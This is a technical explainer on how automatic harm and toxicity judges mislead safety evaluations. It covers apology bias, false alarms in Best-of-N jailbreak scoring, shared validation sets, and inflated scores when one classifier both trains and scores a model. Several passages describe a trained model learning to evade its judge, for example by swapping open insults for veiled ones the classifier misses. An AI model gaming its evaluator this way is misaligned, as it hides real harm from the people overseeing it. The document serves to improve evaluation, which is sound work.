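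In one test, the judges compared a response with a copy that began with an apology and a claim to be unable to answer. The rest of the copy was unchanged, so the correct verdict was a tie. A second test compared responses from two models and measured how much one model's win rate changed when all its responses began with the apology. The table gives the results for seven of the judges, with positive numbers showing a preference for the apology.

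| Judge | Net preference for the apologetic copy | Change in a model's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | 15 points |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% | 10 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 66% | 6 points |
| Mistral Large | 39% | 1 point |
| Command R Plus | −2% | 1 point |
| Command R | −49% | −8 points |

The paper's best-known figure, that an apology can shift preferences by up to 98%, comes from the test with identical copies. It exaggerates the practical effect because, when the apology is the only difference between two responses, even a slight preference for it can decide every pair. A 15-point change in win rate is a better guide to real comparisons and is still large enough to reverse many rankings.

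Swapping the order of the two responses shifted win rates by up to 29 points, but a team can largely cancel this bias by running every comparison in both orders. Making a response longer without changing its meaning moved win rates by less than 2.5 points. Several judges marked responses down for including an invented source. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant count this as a bias, but the penalty may have been justified, since a fake source can make misinformation more convincing.

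Judges that agreed more with the human labels weren't necessarily less sensitive to such changes. If 80% of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can score well by recognising apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reduced the effects, but didn't remove them, by combining three judges chosen partly because some of their biases were opposed. They chose these judges using results from the same tests, so part of the improvement may be luck.

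The judges in this study date from 2024 or earlier and chose between responses, so we can't tell from it how much an apology changes the recall of a current judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. As an invented example of how apologies could reverse a ranking, suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies without an apology but only 40% of those with one, and has a false positive rate of 5%. System A apologises in 20% of its harmful replies and system B in 80%, so the judge's recall is 0.80 on A and 0.50 on B. If 30% of A's replies and 40% of B's are harmful, the judge reports harm rates of 27.5% for A and 23% for B, reversing their true order because it misses a larger share of B's harmful replies.

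### One flag among many outputs

False alarms accumulate when a single flagged output is enough to count an attack as successful, as with Best-of-N. If all N outputs for a request are harmless and the judge's errors are independent, then

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − false positive rate)ᴺ.

| Harmless outputs per request | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 5% |
|---:|---:|---:|
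| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

This can reverse a comparison of attacks. Suppose a judge has a recall of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 1%. Attack X uses one output per request and truly succeeds on 40% of requests. Attack Y uses 100 outputs per request and gets one harmful output on 10% of requests and none on the rest. The judge's labels give success rates of 33% for X and 66% for Y, even though the judge labels about 99% of Y's individual outputs correctly.

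A flag that appears only after many attempts at a request is more likely to be a false alarm. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this for automatic checkers of mathematical solutions, and the same calculation applies to harm judges. Suppose a judge catches every harmful output and has a false positive rate of 1%. If it flags one output in ten for some request, about 9% of those flags are false alarms. If it flags one in 50, about half are. If every output were harmless, it would still flag one in 100 on average.

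These calculations assume independent errors. If the judge's false alarms all fell on the same few requests, sampling more outputs would add few new false successes. Real attacks can also produce several harmful outputs for each successful request, which makes it less likely that a request counts as a success only because of false alarms. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that correcting for false alarms lowered some success rates sharply. But the correction often affected repeated sampling less than the single-response baseline, because most runs with repeated sampling had several harmful outputs. The correction may favour repeated sampling too much if false alarms for the same request tend to occur together.

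Correcting for false alarms changed the order of attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, but the evidence doesn't show that repeated sampling always exaggerates success. A fair comparison uses the same number of outputs per request for every attack. A team can also require more than one flag before counting a request as a success. With 100 harmless outputs and a false positive rate of 1%, requiring three flags lowers the chance of a false success from 63% to 8%, though it also excludes requests for which the attack obtained only one or two harmful outputs.

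### One validation set for two systems

The Rogan–Gladen correction can make a ranking error worse when it uses recall and specificity measured on only one system. Suppose a team has validated the judge only on system A and applies the resulting recall of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95 to both systems. A's corrected harm rate is 2.0%, which is right, but B's is (0.0531 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.4%, when its true rate is 3%. The correction has widened B's false lead from 1.2 percentage points to 1.6.

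Fiedler explains why this happens. When both systems share one validation set, the specificity cancels and

corrected difference = measured difference / J.

A shared correction therefore can't change the order of two systems if the judge does better than guessing. It only enlarges the measured gap, and does so more when J is low. Using B's own specificity of 0.97 would give the correct 3%.

Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of five points. The judge's J was 0.3 on one model and between 0.3 and 0.6 on the other. The shared correction became more biased as the difference in J grew. When J differed by 0.3, the corrected gap was further from the truth than the uncorrected one, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model stayed reliable throughout.

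Fiedler's exam data gave worse results. Two language models judged whether the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B led to the correct answers on MMLU-Pro. The data concern correctness rather than harm, but the algebra is the same. Fiedler used a third of the questions for validation. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an older model the team had already checked. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

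| Subject and judge | True | Uncorrected | Shared correction | Separate corrections | Tuned prediction-powered inference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

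In all four rows, the 95% interval around the shared correction excludes the true difference. In biology, the interval appears to be strong evidence for the wrong model. The intervals from separate Rogan–Gladen corrections contain the true difference but are 26 to 116 points wide. Tuned prediction-powered inference did best, using no more labels in total than the shared correction, but it still exaggerated Gemma's lead in biology about threefold. All the figures for a subject come from one random split of its questions, so chance may have contributed to that error.

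Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. This check clearly flagged a problem in biology, where J was lower on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's by 0.29 for one judge and 0.35 for the other, and both intervals were well below zero. But the check can miss problems, and Fiedler treats an interval that includes zero as necessary but not sufficient for models to share a validation set.

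In the engineering results, the interval for the difference in J between Gemma and Qwen was −0.25 to 0.04, which includes zero. Yet Mistral Large recognised 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Its recall of correct answers was slightly higher for Gemma, which partly offset the gap in specificity when Fiedler combined the two into J. Teams should therefore compare recall and specificity separately, as well as J.

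### What a sound comparison costs

The remedy is for people to label outputs from every system in the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack. Fiedler adds that sharing a validation set across systems saves fewer labels than it seems to, because a team needs labels from each system to find out whether sharing is justified.

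For systems A and B from the start of the section, checking the judge takes about as many human labels as measuring the true difference directly. The table gives the number of labels needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, assuming unlimited judge verdicts.

| Aim and method | Human labels per system |
|---|---:|
| Show that B is more harmful, human labels alone | 3,820 |
| Same, with both systems answering the same prompts | 1,950 |
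| Same as the first row, but using the judge's verdicts to choose outputs for labelling | 1,430 |
| Show that the judge's specificity differs between A and B | 1,500 harmless outputs |

At two minutes per label, the method that needs the fewest labels to show that B is more harmful takes about 95 hours for the two systems. The method in the third row uses Neyman allocation between the flagged and passed outputs of each system. It doesn't assume equal error rates, because it uses the labels to estimate how often flagged and passed outputs are harmful in each system. A team with time for the specificity check therefore also has time to estimate the difference directly.

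Using the same prompts for both systems helps because some prompts are more likely to lead any system to a harmful reply. The figure of 1,950 assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' labels, meaning about 63% of the prompts that lead A to a harmful reply also lead B to one. With less overlap, pairing helps less. Pairing doesn't make the judge's errors equal for the two systems, so the team still has to label responses from both.

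Crayton used this design to compare prompts. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer labelled unsupported claims in the answers. In a balanced audit of 288 responses, the scorer's overall F1 was 0.92, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompt wordings. Each wording had only 48 responses, and the differences in false positive rate were not statistically significant.

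The paired audit gave clearer evidence. It covered 300 combinations of model and question, each with responses to four follow-up prompts. Using the scorer's labels, prompts that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with neutral prompts. Using the reference labels, the increase was only 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). Because the reference labels came from another language model, the audit shows that two automatic methods disagreed about the comparison, but not that people would have agreed with the reference.

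Crayton also applied a separate Rogan–Gladen correction to each wording in another pair of prompts, using the 48 audited responses per wording. The corrected difference was 3.2 points (interval −14.6 to 19.7). Labelling the 300 pairs directly gave a difference of 7.0 points (interval 2.1 to 11.8).

The interval should be for the difference between the two systems, because their separate 95% intervals can overlap even when that difference is statistically significant. If both systems answered the same prompts, the calculation should also resample whole prompts and keep each pair of responses together, as Fiedler did with questions, so that the interval reflects the precision gained from pairing.

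## Why can gains look too large when one classifier trains and scores a model?

Comparing a model before and after safety training means comparing two systems, so the result is unreliable if the judge's error rates differ between them. Training a model against a harm judge can create such a difference. The model learns to avoid what the judge flags, but nothing discourages the harmful outputs that the judge misses, and the same judge misses them again when it scores the trained model.

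### A 90% fall in the score

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs before training and 10% of them are toxic. The example judge flags 12.5% of the outputs. Training then replaces 90% of the flagged outputs with harmless ones that the judge passes, and leaves the rest unchanged.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Toxic outputs that the judge flags | 800 | 80 |
| Toxic outputs that the judge passes | 200 | 200 |
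| Harmless outputs that the judge flags | 450 | 45 |
| Harmless outputs that the judge passes | 8,550 | 9,675 |
| Share flagged | 12.5% | 1.25% |
| True share toxic | 10% | 2.8% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Agreement with human labels | 93.5% | 97.6% |

The score falls by 90%, but true toxicity falls by only 72%. That is a large improvement, but the model is still more than twice as toxic as its score suggests. The judge's recall drops from 0.80 to 0.29, although the judge itself is unchanged, because training removed the kinds of toxicity it detects. A team that checked only agreement with human labels would think the judge had become more accurate.

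The Rogan–Gladen correction fails if the team still uses the old recall and specificity, because it gives an impossible rate of (0.0125 − 0.05) / 0.75 = −5%. Reusing the old toxic shares of flagged and passed outputs gives 3.1%. This works much better here because this training left both shares almost unchanged, but other kinds of training could change them a lot.

A second round of the same training would cut the score by another 90%, to 0.125%, but true toxicity would fall only from 2.8% to 2.1%. More rounds could never bring it below 2%, because the judge misses the other 200 toxic outputs every time.

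The model could also learn to replace open insults with veiled ones that the judge misses. If such insults replaced a quarter of the 720 toxic outputs that training removed, true toxicity after the first round would be 4.6%, but the score would still be 1.25%.

### How a classifier enters training

A classifier can filter the training data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored web documents with Perspective API and trained language models only on those below a cut-off. A classifier can also label examples as toxic or harmless to teach another model the difference. It can steer generation without changing the model, for example by scoring several candidate replies so that the system returns the one with the lowest score.

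Finally, a classifier can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model towards outputs that score well. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used Perspective as the reward. This use probably carries the greatest risk of an inflated score, because the model gets many chances to find outputs that the classifier wrongly passes, whereas a data filter acts only once. Attacks that use a judge's feedback have the opposite problem, because they can collect outputs that the judge wrongly flags.

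Using a different classifier for the final score helps only if it catches toxic outputs that the first one misses. Two classifiers trained on similar comments with similar labels may well miss the same ones. The table compares four ways of scoring the model from the example. All three judges have a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 before training. The "related" judge catches 90% of the toxic outputs that the training judge catches but only 40% of those the training judge misses, and it shares half of the training judge's false alarms.

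| Scored by | Flagged before | Flagged after | Fall | Toxic share after training, with the old correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training judge | 12.5% | 1.25% | 90% | −5.0% |
| Related judge | 12.5% | 4.3% | 66% | −0.9% |
| Judge with independent errors | 12.5% | 7.1% | 43% | 2.8% |
| People | 10% | 2.8% | 72% | not needed |

The independent judge's uncorrected score understates the improvement because the judge still wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs. Correcting the score recovers the true rate because the judge's recall and specificity haven't changed. The related judge's 66% is close to the truth only because its false alarms happen to offset much of the toxicity it misses.

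### Challenges in detoxifying language models

Welbl and colleagues, then at DeepMind, compared human and automatic scores for three methods of reducing toxicity in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters:

- They filtered the training data with Perspective. The strictest version kept only documents scoring 0.05 or less, which was 22% of the total.
- They filtered the outputs with a separate classifier, built on the language model BERT. The system generated up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first with a very low score, or the lowest-scoring one if none was low enough.
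- They used PPLM, a method that adjusts the model's internal activations as it writes, guided by a small classifier.

For the automatic score, the model continued each prompt 25 times, and the researchers counted the prompts for which Perspective scored at least one continuation above 0.5. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. The table gives results for the non-toxic prompts, and the rank correlation between each classifier's scores and the human ratings across both toxic and non-toxic prompts.

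| Method | Prompts with a continuation above 0.5 | Perspective's correlation with people | BERT classifier's correlation with people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 44% | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Strictest data filter | 17% | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Output filter | 5% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| PPLM | 25% | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Data and output filters | 1% | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All three | 1% | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The researchers chose BERT for the output filter to avoid filtering and scoring with the same classifier. The BERT filter still caused a large fall in Perspective's score, larger than the fall from the data filter that used Perspective itself. This isn't surprising, since an output filter acts on every reply, and both classifiers learned from online comments that people had rated for toxicity.

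The correlations only partly fit the idea that a classifier gets worse at judging a model it helped to train. Filtering the data with Perspective weakened Perspective's correlation with human labels and hardly changed the BERT classifier's. But filtering the outputs with the BERT classifier didn't weaken its own correlation, and Perspective's correlation was as strong with all three methods combined as with none. Each correlation comes from about 300 texts and depends on the mixture of texts in the sample, so small differences mean little.

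At least three people rated each text in the human study. A random sample would have contained few texts with high Perspective scores, especially after detoxification, so the researchers sorted the texts into four bands by score and took 15% of each sample from each of the two highest bands. They weighted the ratings to correct for this oversampling. To protect the raters, they limited texts scoring above 0.5 to 30% of the total.

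Average human ratings did improve, and methods with a lower average Perspective score generally also had a lower average human toxicity rating. The clearest published figures come from a smaller test with tweets as prompts, which compared the original model with the one trained on the most strictly filtered data. On a scale from 0 to 1, average human toxicity ratings fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for tweets in White-aligned English. Across both groups, the fall was 0.075, with a margin of error of nearly 0.07. The human ratings therefore confirmed the improvement, but the test was too small to show how large it was.

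### False alarms and misses after training

After detoxification, people judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic, and this share grew as the researchers used stronger methods or combined them. But with all three methods combined, only three texts in the human sample came from the highest score band, so there is little evidence for that combination.

Many false alarms mentioned an identity. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's continuations that scored above 0.5, and in 30.2% after the strictest data filter. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged about a third to be false alarms, a third toxic and a third unclear.

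False alarms make the trained model look more toxic than it is, and misses make it look less toxic. The first worked example held precision at 64%, so it showed only the effect of misses. If training instead removes 95% of the toxic outputs that the judge flags but only half of its false alarms, the judge then flags 40 toxic outputs and 225 harmless ones, and its precision is 15%. It still misses 200 toxic outputs, and true toxicity is 2.4%.

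If the team kept training until the judge flagged nothing, the score would fall from 2.65% to zero, but true toxicity would fall only from 2.4% to 2%. Most of the drop in the score would come from the model learning to avoid harmless text that the judge flags. Welbl and colleagues likewise doubt that further reductions in very low scores would make a model less toxic to people.

The human study is much better evidence about false alarms than about misses. Only about 105 of the 300 texts for each method came from the lowest band of scores, which probably contained most of the detoxified model's outputs. If 2% of the texts in that band were toxic, the sample would contain about two toxic texts from it.

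Avoiding harmless text also has drawbacks. The strictest data filter made the model worse at predicting text, especially text about or by marginalised groups. Accuracy fell from 50% to 35% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use the context of a longer passage.

### DExperts and a second scorer

*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that wasn't trained on Perspective's scores. The researchers trained one small language model on comments that no human rater had called toxic and another on comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic. Both sets came from a competition run by Jigsaw, Perspective's developer. As the main model, GPT-2, generates each word, DExperts raises the probability of words that are more likely under the first small model than under the second.

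Perspective did help to train DAPT, one of the methods compared with DExperts. DAPT continues GPT-2's training on the 2% of web documents with the lowest Perspective scores. Another of these methods, GeDi, steers GPT-2 word by word with a second language model trained to distinguish toxic text.

According to Perspective, DExperts cut the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 52% to 13%. Three people also compared each of 960 pairs of continuations, and they chose DExperts as less toxic more often than each of its four rivals. Against plain GPT-2, the difference was 10 percentage points.

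That difference and the 75% fall in the score measure different things, so their sizes can't be compared directly. A prompt counts as toxic if any of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every GPT-2 continuation had the same chance of being toxic, a rate of 52% per prompt would mean about 3% per continuation. Most of the pairs that people read therefore probably contained nothing toxic. Comparisons like this can confirm that a method reduced toxicity, but not that it did so by 75%.

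Yi, Wang and colleagues later tested the same methods with a different classifier in *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024). The table shows how much the share of non-toxic prompts with a toxic continuation fell.

| Method | Fall according to Perspective | Fall according to the second classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| DExperts | 75% | 73% |
| GeDi | 58% | 37% |
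| DAPT | 31% | 53% |

The gain from DExperts remained, but GeDi and DAPT swapped ranks. The two tests used different samples of prompts, which may partly explain the change. The second classifier seems to have been trained on RealToxicityPrompts, whose toxicity scores come from Perspective, so its result for DExperts isn't independent confirmation. Yi and colleagues call for human evaluation because automatic scores may exaggerate the effects of detoxification.

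### Perspective as both reward and score

Lu and colleagues give the most direct example of one classifier in both roles. Their method, Quark, repeats three steps. First, GPT-2 writes continuations of training prompts and Perspective scores them. Second, Quark sorts the continuations into five groups by score and attaches a marker to each group. Third, the model trains on all five groups and learns which marker goes with which kind of text, with a penalty for moving too far from the original GPT-2. In use, the model always receives the marker for the least toxic group.

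Perspective then scored the resulting model on new prompts. The share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 3.5% for Quark, compared with 52% for GPT-2. People also compared Quark's continuations in pairs with those from six other models. The table shows five of these comparisons, including one with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that also used Perspective as its reward.

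| Compared with Quark | Its toxic rate according to Perspective | People found Quark less toxic | People found the other model less toxic |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 21% | 7% |
| DAPT | 36.0% | 12% | 12% |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 14% | 10% |
| PPO | 4.4% | 12% | 12% |

People confirmed that Quark was less toxic than GPT-2. But DAPT's toxicity rate was ten times Quark's according to Perspective, while people rated the two equally toxic. Lu and colleagues write that people rated Quark less toxic than every other model. That isn't true of DAPT and PPO on these prompts, but it is on a second set, for writing stories, where people preferred Quark to DAPT by 16% to 10% and to PPO by 15% to 8%.

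The tie with DAPT suggests that Perspective exaggerated Quark's advantage, but doesn't prove it. With 1,200 comparisons across six pairs of models, the margin of error for each pair is at least 7 percentage points, so people might have had a modest preference for Quark that the test was too small to detect.

All of these studies measured how rude short continuations were, and most used GPT-2, a model from 2019. They show that a classifier's score can exaggerate a gain, and that human raters can still confirm a real one. They leave open how far the score and human ratings would differ for a current model whose reward comes from a guard model or a prompted language model.

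### When the classifier changes between scores

A model can also appear to improve because it was scored with a newer version of the classifier than the baseline was. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored old texts with Perspective. The number of RealToxicityPrompts prompts that scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676 even though the prompts were unchanged, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%).

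They found the same effect in research on detoxification. UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, had an average worst score of 33.2% over 25 continuations. When they rescored the same continuations with the later version of the classifier, this fell to 23.6%. A researcher who scored a new method with the later version and copied UDDIA's published result would see an improvement of almost 10 points even if the two methods produced identical text. Different methods' scores also changed by different amounts, so no single adjustment would make old and new results comparable.

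This problem may affect the comparison between Quark and other methods. Lu and colleagues scored Quark in the first half of 2022, but copied the results for GPT-2, DAPT, GeDi and DExperts from Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper. If an update in between made Perspective give the same text lower toxicity scores, part of Quark's advantage comes from that update. An update is very unlikely to explain the whole fall from 52% to 3.5%. The result for PPO doesn't have this problem, because Lu and colleagues ran that method themselves.

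Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs with the date of scoring, and that anyone comparing methods rescore all the outputs at the same time. Once Jigsaw has closed Perspective, researchers who still have the outputs can rescore them all with another judge, but they can't add new Perspective scores to the old ones.

### Which safeguards work?

A separately trained judge is an easy safeguard to add, but a team should check that its errors differ from the training judge's. Before training starts, the team can have people label a sample of outputs that the training judge passed, then count how many of the toxic ones the second judge catches. In the example, the independent judge would catch 80% of them and the related judge only 40%. This check needs a fair number of missed harms to be reliable, and it doesn't cover new kinds of harm that appear during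 training.

The team still needs human labels when the two judges disagree. Yi and colleagues found that Llama Guard flagged more replies from a chatbot after three detoxification methods than before. They suspect it was reacting to the replies' style as well as their meaning.

A hidden judge is one that the team keeps out of training and doesn't consult until the end. The model can't learn this judge's weaknesses directly, but the judge can still share weaknesses with the training judge. It also stops being hidden once the team uses it to choose between versions of the model. Suppose a team has 20 trained versions, all with a true toxicity of 2.8%, and the independent judge scores 1,000 outputs from each. The scores average 7.1%, but the lowest of the 20 would typically be about 5.6% by luck. After correction for the judge's errors, the version with that score would appear to have a toxicity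 of 0.8%. Scoring new outputs from the chosen version removes this error.

Fresh human labels after training are the strongest safeguard, because they don't depend on the judge's old error rates. If people label 1,000 random outputs before training and another 1,000 after it, and find the expected 100 and 28 toxic ones, the 95% interval for the fall in toxicity is about 58% to 81%, which rules out the 90% fall implied by the judge's score. The labellers should read the two sets mixed together, without knowing which is which, so that expecting an improvement doesn't affect their labels.

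The judge's verdicts save fewer human labels after training. In the example, tuned prediction-powered inference with 100 random labels and unlimited verdicts is as precise as 186 random labels alone before training, but only as precise as 121 afterwards, because the judge now misses most of the toxic outputs.

The sample must also include enough outputs with low scores. The judge passed 20% of all toxic outputs before training and 71% after it. Neyman allocation would give the passed outputs about 69% of the human labels before training and 96% after it.
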